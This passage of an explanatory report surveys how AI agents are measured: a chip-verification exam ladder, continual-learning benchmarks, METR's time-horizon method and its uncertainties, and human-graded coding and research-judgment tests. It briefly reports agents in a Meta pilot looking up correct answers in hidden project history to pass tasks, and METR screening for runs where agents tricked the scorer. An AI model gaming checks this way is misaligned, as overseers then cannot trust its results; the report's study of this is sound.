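| 2 | Find out whether a counter in the chip can be trusted, and explain every wrong reading | The list of fixes | 26 |
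| 3 | Adapt the fixes to the old design and show that nothing else has changed | The finding that one fix needs a signal the old design lacks; all the counter tests | 28 |
| 4 | Show the security architect which security fixes matter | The list of fixes, rechecked for a new prototype; the working patches | 32 |
| 5 | Write a notice of known faults for customers who own two older chips | The counter and security tests, rerun on an even older design | 36 |

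Experience helps at level 3 of the ladder, where an agent that noted the missing signal in level 1 can start adapting the fix straight away. An agent that didn't may apply the fix as published and then have to work out why it failed. At level 5, the agent can't simply reuse its earlier findings, because the older chip may not have the same bugs. It has to repeat its measurements and correct an earlier draft wherever they disagree with it.

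The team tested 17 combinations of harness and model, each in two separate runs. In the first run, the agent had one attempt at each level. In the second, an agent that failed was told the general area of the problem and could revise its work once.

| Harness and model | Levels passed, one attempt | Levels passed, with feedback and one revision | All five levels, with feedback and one revision |
|---|---|---|---|
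| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| Hermes-Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | 13.3% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

The best system passed 47.7% of levels and finished 28 of the 120 ladders. The median gain from feedback and a revision was 5.3 percentage points. Hermes-Agent beat OpenClaw with all six models tested in both harnesses, by an average of 11.4 points in the second run. Better memory might explain some of this gap, but the two harnesses also differ in other ways.

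A failure at any level of a ladder counts as a failure at every level above it, so scores can fall at higher levels even if the agent isn't getting worse as it works. In the second run, the median system passed the first level of 62.5% of ladders and all five levels of only 8.3%. But among ladders where an agent had passed the fourth level, the median system passed the fifth 80% of the time, compared with 55% for the step from first to second. This increase doesn't prove that agents learn, because the ladders where an agent passes four levels are the ones that suit it.

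The passing standard is also strict, because an agent fails a level if it misses one checklist item. The average checklist grows from 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth. An agent that got each item right 99% of the time, independently, would pass 83% of first levels and 69% of fifth levels with no change in ability. The automatic grader agreed with human graders on 96.9% of items, but wrongly marking one item as failed is enough to fail a level.

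The exam's biggest limitation is that it doesn't compare agents with and without memory. The team says that measuring what retained knowledge contributes would require a separate run that resets the harness to its starting knowledge before each task. Without that run, nobody can tell whether an agent passed its hundredth ladder because of the first 99 or would have passed it anyway. The 5.3-point gain doesn't settle this, because an agent that forgot everything between tasks could also benefit from a hint and a second try. Even within a ladder, an agent with no notes could open the list of fixes it submitted at level 1. The exam is therefore weak evidence about whether agents learn from their work, though it is good evidence about how much linked professional work they could do in late 2026.

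### With and without memory

Continual Learning Bench, from June 2026, makes the missing comparison. Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh each time. They define the gain as

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

where r_with and r_without are the average scores with and without experience, and r_max is the highest possible score. A system that scores 0.40 fresh and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%. It has captured a quarter of the improvement open to it.

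The tests cover six areas, including sales forecasting, poker and work in an unfamiliar codebase. Each has a hidden pattern, such as an opponent's habits, that an agent can discover only by doing the work.

| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, one continuous session | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
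| Rewrites a notepad at each step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Mem0: extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Keeps the whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| ACE: updates a playbook after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Rewrites a notepad at each step | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Experience makes agents better, but the best system captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. That conclusion is a bit strong, as Mem0 tied with the plain history on GPT-5.4 and most of the margins of error are between 3 and 9 points. Still, it seems clear that elaborate memory isn't worth much by default, since ACE cost over three times as much as the plain history and gained less than half as much.

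The averages hide big differences between tasks. Claude Code gained 65% on sales forecasting. On a task about inferring patterns across medical studies, no system learned much, and agents seemed to mistake coincidental correlations for real patterns.

In the Meta study, Froger and colleagues made a similar comparison on ordinary tasks, which an agent can solve without having seen the others. They ran the same tasks in fresh sessions and in continuous sessions of up to 40 tasks. Experience didn't raise average accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 2 points of their fresh-session scores, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell by 5.9 points. The agents wrote 20–60% less text per task, but they also became less consistent. GPT-5.4's average on coding tasks barely changed, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

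The most dramatic improvement in that study came from a faulty set-up in a pilot run. Agents discovered on early tasks that they could look up the correct answers in hidden project history, and by the third task they were succeeding every time. Agents that started each task in a fresh session never improved this way, because each reset erased the discovery. Experience helps an agent get better at whatever passes the check, so the quality of the check matters even more for agents that remember.

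Froger and colleagues also tried training a 30-billion-parameter model to work with a long history. They gave it a session already containing about 100,000 tokens of earlier work, including failures, and had it continue with six more tasks. The reward for each task was 85% its own result and 15% the average result of the tasks after it, so the model earned less if it left problems that hurt later tasks. Before this training, the model did 20.2 points worse on coding tasks in a continuous session than in fresh ones. Afterwards the gap was 6.0 points, though the training had included no coding tasks. Ordinary training on single tasks left the gap at 21.9 points. Training on one task at a time after a long, messy history cut it to 6.3, so most of the benefit came from practising with such a history. In terms of the update rule, this training changed θ once, before deployment, so that the agent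 would make better use of s.

### Is continual learning the main missing ability?

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that models are less useful because they don't retain what they learn on the job. After spending perhaps a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce the podcast, he concluded that it is hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of these models. An employee is useful after six months mainly because of what they have learned about the job, but a model starts each session without that knowledge.

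Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added that AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this would make little sense if a system that learns on the job like a person were close. He also claimed that no set of skills chosen in advance could automate even one job, because every job demands judgment and context that differ from person to person and day to day. He dismissed slow adoption as an excuse, arguing that companies would already be using AI far more widely if it could do the work.

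Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that continual learning is important. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen (2026) reports a growing sense that it is one of the areas where the gap between humans and AI is largest, but thinks the field spent years on the wrong problems.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI countered on Interconnects that Patel describes "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that a model could do the job without changing its weights if a harness supplied enough of the right context. Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once someone works out how to get an AI to do something, it stays worked out. A firm might not need an agent that learns if a person can write the lesson down once and every copy of the agent can read it.

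A third group expects agents to start learning by updating their weights. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that weight-based methods may be closer than most people assume. As of October 2026, the Continual Learning Exam team still described agents such as Codex as learning through memory and skill workflows that their developers had designed in advance.

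The best evidence for Patel is that agents have shown only small gains from experience. Even with access to the whole history, the best agents captured a quarter of the available improvement, and on ordinary tasks they got faster but not more accurate. The results on pitfalls suggest that supplying the right context isn't always enough. The best evidence for Lambert is that changing only the harness or the training has produced large gains. Models did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games once the harness stopped discarding their reasoning, and the Meta team removed most of a 20-point deficit with no learning after deployment. The Meta result also weakens Patel's argument about training environments, because companies can use such environments to teach a model to handle its own past, just as they use them to teach it Excel.

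We think Patel is right that the agents in these tests don't learn a job as a capable new employee would. But the tests don't show that updating the agents' weights would fix this. Continual Learning Bench didn't include any system that updates its weights, and the models it tested, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, are now several releases old. A more decisive experiment would take three versions of a current agent, one with notes, one with weight updates and one with neither, and compare how much each improved over several months in the same job.

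## How is the length of task an agent can finish measured?

The tests described so far score agents in levels passed, questions answered or simulated dollars, so it is hard to compare tests or judge the size of an improvement. METR's time horizon converts test results into a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would take to do the same work. The horizon measures something much narrower than AI's ability to replace knowledge workers, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting the chart of these horizons, often with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large proportion of those workers.

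### From tasks to a time horizon

METR's method has five steps.

1. Collect tasks. The set that METR used for most of 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. One of the longer ones, which Understanding AI describes, is to speed up a program for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips without breaking anything. Human programmers need about eight hours for it. Every task comes with clear instructions and a program that scores the result.
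2. Time skilled people. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For example, times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
3. Run each agent several times on every task, usually six to eight. METR first picks a suitable harness using a small set of practice tasks. Afterwards, software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program.
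4. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty.
5. Read off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is a logistic function, which falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's actual results most likely. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that 20 variations on one problem don't dominate the result.

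The same formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is ¼.

Suppose an imaginary agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. The 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon, so β is ⅔, and the two horizons determine the rest of the curve.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success (illustrative) |
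|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% |
| 36 minutes | 90% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 61% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 35% |

This agent's success rate falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. It fails one time in ten on tasks that take a person about half an hour, but still has about a one-in-three chance of finishing a task that takes a person a full working week.

The one-minute figure for 99% is unreliable because 99% horizons depend heavily on the choice of curve. The half-life model would put this agent's 99% horizon at 14 minutes. More data would help, but METR says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that such tasks are hard to design and time. A few broken tasks would also ruin the estimate. If one scoring program in a hundred rejects correct answers, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. For these reasons, METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, though it expects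 them to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A 16-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the agent works. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and have to look up less.

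The people in the comparison are skilled but new to the project, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the company's code. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. Someone who had worked on the project for a year might need far less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

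A time horizon doesn't measure the share of a job that an agent can do. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and meeting standards that no program can score, and METR's tasks leave out nearly all of that. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

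A 50% success rate can average over tasks of similar length on which an agent's reliability varies widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that could tell these groups apart beforehand would get much more reliable work from the agent than the 50% figure suggests.

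### How fast horizons have grown

METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling covers the same distance, and fits a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. In the March 2025 paper that introduced the method, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from a few seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for the best models at the time.

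METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the originals were confusing, easy to cheat on or badly scored. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. With the revised tasks, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed, but recent growth looked faster.

| Task set | Models released | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
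|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original, 170 tasks | 2023 onwards | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Original, 170 tasks | 2024 onwards | 109 days | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times |

The 131-day estimate, or about 4.3 months, has a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The two task sets give different results because the estimates changed at both ends of the trend line. With the new tasks, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The models had not changed, so the measured speed of progress depends partly on which tasks METR includes. METR accepts this, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, a natural result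 of adding tasks without a rigid rule for choosing them.

The starting date matters even more. On the newer tasks, a trend line that starts in 2024 implies annual growth more than twice as fast as one that starts in 2023. Starting later better reflects current training methods but leaves fewer models to fit.

By May 2026, models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. The set had no task longer than 30 hours, so it couldn't show where a strong agent starts to fail.

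METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), assessed public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Faisal, who relays reporting by The Information, the update added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. It found that horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year, and that the best models' horizons are near a working week.

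A growth rate calculated from the old and new results together would be unreliable, because they come from different tasks and the February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. That estimate put its horizon at about 12 hours. If the best models reached 40 hours in November, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than every 3.6 months. Using the low end of the February confidence interval would give a doubling time of about three months, and using the high end would imply that horizons had shrunk.

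METR also found that, for models released up to March 2025, exponential growth fitted the trend much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Until the data show a slowdown, small changes in them would give very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the data, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

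### How certain is one model's horizon?

The 12-hour time horizon estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Few of the tasks are very long, and the model solved too many of those for the data to rule out a very high horizon. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

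METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from the ones it has, refitting the curve each time, and measuring how much the result changes. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post that criticises the width of the intervals, someone apparently on METR's staff concedes that they are large but maintains that differences between models are generally significant, because the choice of tasks affects every model. Tasks that happen to suit AI, for example, raise the scores of old and new models together. The same person calls the shortage of long tasks a "real problem" and accepts that METR couldn't accurately measure Opus 4.6.

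A handful of tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of this drop came from removing five machine-learning research tasks on which it had scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model was probably just very good at that kind of problem.

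The curve's shape can also distort the estimate. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post by the pseudonymous shash42, objects to drawing large conclusions about AI from "just 14 samples" and gives an example of a bad fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

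Failures on easy tasks can distort the curve in the opposite direction. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take seconds, but models occasionally fail them. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises it at the long end, where there is little data to constrain it. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The 50% horizon can therefore fall when an agent improves, so it needs to be interpreted with some caution.

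Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Almost all of the resulting estimates stayed within the published intervals. METR had also mistakenly included a penalty in the fitting procedure that made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting this in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

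So the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was probably a bit high. But the evidence that the model was a big advance doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the same corrections would also lower the estimates for other recent models, though by less.

### Estimated human times

A time horizon can be only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that METR had no valid measurement of human time for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for long tasks. By January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Timing people will get harder as tasks get longer, since having four people do a 40-hour task takes a month of skilled labour.

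METR measured how noisy the times are by comparing repeated attempts at the same tasks. It found that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true time, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four, so a task that METR lists at 12 hours might really take three hours.

This noise makes the results less precise and also biases them. METR is more likely to have overestimated the times of the tasks it lists as longest, just as the highest exam scores partly reflect good luck, so an agent that completes those tasks seems more capable than it is. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to a data set with no noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by roughly 25 to 40%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

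Another bias makes the measured horizons too short. METR averages only successful human attempts, which can leave out people who would have finished with more time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

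The doubling time is much more robust, moving by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is too, so the line on the chart moves up or down but its slope stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. For example, if stronger engineers tended to take the harder tasks, METR would underestimate the length of long tasks relative to short ones, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

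These checks suggest that errors in the human times affect the trend less than the choice of tasks does, which changed the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%. Both matter a lot when estimating a particular model's horizon, and an error of a factor of two would not be surprising.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

The gap between models' 50% and 80% horizons seems to have grown since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was already shorter than that, at about a quarter. *tdko's shortform* gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. METR's results for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, whereas the half-life model would have predicted nearly four hours.

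Part of this widening is probably an artefact. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Noise in the human times has the same effect for the strongest models. METR also tried giving every model the same slope, which predicted results on unseen task families better than its standard method. For Opus 4.6, the shared slope implies a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. Correcting the standard curve for noise gives a ratio of about a sixth.

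The true ratio is therefore probably closer to a fifth or a sixth than to a tenth, still well below the 0.32 that the half-life model predicts. GPT-5's split results on tasks of similar length suggest that the mix of easy and hard tasks described earlier partly explains this gap.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares a logistic curve with the exponential decay curve used in the half-life model on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. Neither curve explains how agents fail, and the study treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary rather than an explanation of how a model's reasoning fails on harder problems.

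### Is a longer task a harder one?

The method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a technique from exam design that estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In one of their versions, the formula is

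log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where α is the model's ability and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, as long as it never went down.

They found that difficulty barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, and follows close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 25-minute task is hardly harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight-line version did on all 12 measures they used.

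The finding matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these models' corrected horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new methods nearly agree. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, it rose almost exactly along METR's line. METR's chart may therefore track models' ability more accurately than the length of task they can finish.

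The larger worry is that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length for tasks longer than a day. There could be another flat stretch beyond the range of the data. If 40-hour tasks are hardly harder than 20-hour ones, a model could double its horizon with little real improvement. If difficulty instead rises steeply there, horizons would seem to stall while models kept improving. Researchers can use the longer tasks in the November update to look for a flat stretch, but only if the human times for those tasks are accurate enough.

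Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a much worse guide to whether an AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video understanding, where the two were barely related, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An AI might easily transcribe an hour of speech but fail to judge from a short clip which of two objects is closer. In such areas, a single time horizon doesn't describe an agent's ability very well.

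Where the method works, growth rates tend to agree better across benchmarks than the horizons do. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar analysis to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's 4.3. But it puts Opus 4.6 at 37.7 hours, about three times METR's figure, and the original GPT-4 at 24 minutes, compared with METR's roughly 4 minutes. METR found similar exponential trends in several other areas, also with different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

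An agent with a 40-hour horizon on software might therefore have a horizon of a few hours, or a few minutes, on a company's monthly accounts. METR also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and do substantially worse when reviewers, rather than a program, judge the work as a whole.

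## How good is the work when no automatic test can grade it?

A person has to read a contract or a research proposal to judge it, and may not find out for years whether it was any good. Much valuable work is like this, and agents tend to be worse at it than at work that can be graded automatically, probably because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 attempts at drafting a contract, and a lawyer takes an hour to judge each one. Judging them all would take one lawyer about 50 years. Lawyers would also disagree with one another, and none could tell in an hour which clause will cause a dispute three years later. Training on code avoids most of these problems, because tests cost almost nothing to run and usually give the same answer every time.

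AI developers also have more to gain from coding than from writing. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the US, with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs that pay roughly half as much.

### When a program and a person grade the same work

In open-source software projects, maintainers review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the code. Researchers can therefore grade the same change with both tests and a reviewer.

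In August 2025, METR had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the programmers' tests, and its code passed all of them in 38% of attempts. METR then read 15 of the submissions and judged that a maintainer couldn't merge any of them without substantial extra work.

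| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from failures in the core functionality, the problems were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed them. METR estimated very roughly that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, a third of the time the original work took. Four submissions is a tiny sample, and large projects like these have unusually high standards.

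In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) Four maintainers from three of the projects behind SWE-bench reviewed 296 changes by AI agents and 47 human changes that their projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR took this as a measure of how much reviewers vary and divided every agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

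Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style, but others were for code that broke something else or didn't fix the problem. METR told the maintainers not to mark a change down for lacking tests, which made approval easier to get than in real life. But the agents were at a disadvantage because they got one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

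Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR checked 27 issues for this and found that the tests rejected a valid change on only one. On SWE-bench at least, lenient tests seem to distort scores more than strict ones do.

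The newest model in either study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate of one half describes older models. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which suggests that developers were already working on the problem.

### Tasks that only people can judge

More recent models show a similar contrast between checkable tasks and open-ended ones. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

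Task length doesn't explain where agents do poorly. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents recreating complex programs in a new programming language without seeing the original code, work that would take people weeks. The program being copied gave the agents an exact specification. They were much weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment or a sense of what an adversary would do.

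In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues included two judgment tasks in METR's update on AI capabilities. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs on whether METR could use them in its research. The staff found none of them useful, yet METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Faisal reads these results as compatible, since a promising design isn't necessarily usable. The newest models apparently produce designs that are close to acceptable but that METR wouldn't adopt.

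That result is hard to interpret without a human comparison. The maintainers in the March study rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted, and METR's staff might well reject many of their colleagues' evaluation ideas too.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a data set on which METR (2026) had also tested Opus 5.5 before the model's release. *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) describes LMCA as more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, built by the nonprofit Redwood Research. The test measures how closely a model's scores for the arguments match those given by experts, so a model that spotted a flaw the experts had missed would lose points.

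*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment of research ideas in a similar way. Models saw 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and were asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling on their scores, and the test kept only the preferences they held with strong confidence. Even so, the team estimates that a human researcher would agree with the preferred answer only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error on Fable's score is about ten points either way, so it may have done little better than guessing.

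### TasteVal and the parts of research judgment

AI agents look much better on TasteVal, a test from P-Zero Research. It covers eight AI research tasks, such as fine-tuning a model to do a particular job as well as possible. The model being tested decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, writes the code. A run ends after 40 hours of computing time on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

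P-Zero compared the models with 24 experts from laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources* (2026), Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best human attempt on each task. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the best human attempts, but how much better is very uncertain. With only 24 experts spread over eight tasks, the best human attempt was typically the best of about three.

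Since December 2025, this efficiency has doubled about every three months among frontier models (confidence range 1.7 to 5 months). A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if the pace was steady, frontier models matched the best human attempts around June 2026, less than four months before Opus 5.5 came out.

Models may be so good at choosing experiments and so poor at judging proposals because the two tasks require different kinds of taste. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post about an earlier test, distinguishes strategic taste, which is deciding what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is deciding how to attack it. TasteVal measures tactical taste, because someone else has already chosen the goal and a number shows how close the model has come to it. TASTE comes closer to measuring strategic taste, because the researchers were comparing whole projects.

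TasteVal also gives the model feedback within days, so a model that picks a bad experiment can try something else. A model judging a proposal gets no such feedback. The skill involves judgment, but a program can score the outcome, so developers could train models on tasks like these. Opus 5.5's result is therefore good evidence that agents can run a research project efficiently once somebody has decided what it should achieve, but only weak evidence that they could choose the project themselves.

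### Professional work

The best-known test of professional work is OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI reported that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them, while the economic effects of AI remained muted.

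The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, gave a very different impression. It tests agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture and game design. A project counts as automated only if human reviewers judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as readily as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects. That agent is now well over a year old, so the figure is weak evidence of what agents can do at the end of 2026.

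These results can both be right because the tests involve different kinds of work. GDPval tasks are shorter and come with the relevant files and a clear request. Parity there means that graders like the model's work as much as the expert's about half the time, so many of the model's answers could still be bad. In the Remote Labor Index, one corrupted file or missing component can ruin a project that took a freelancer days. If a project had eight independent pieces and an agent had an even chance of matching an expert on each, it would match on all eight only 0.4% of the time. The freelance projects also rely more on video, 3D models and other visual formats, which agents have handled less well than text.

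Todd gives a more recent example from law. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of the tasks in the company Harvey's benchmark of realistic legal work. By November, GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%. This is fast progress, but the model still failed most of the tasks.

Epoch AI's article also includes an informal test in which a staff member gave three pieces of his own work to agents from early 2026.

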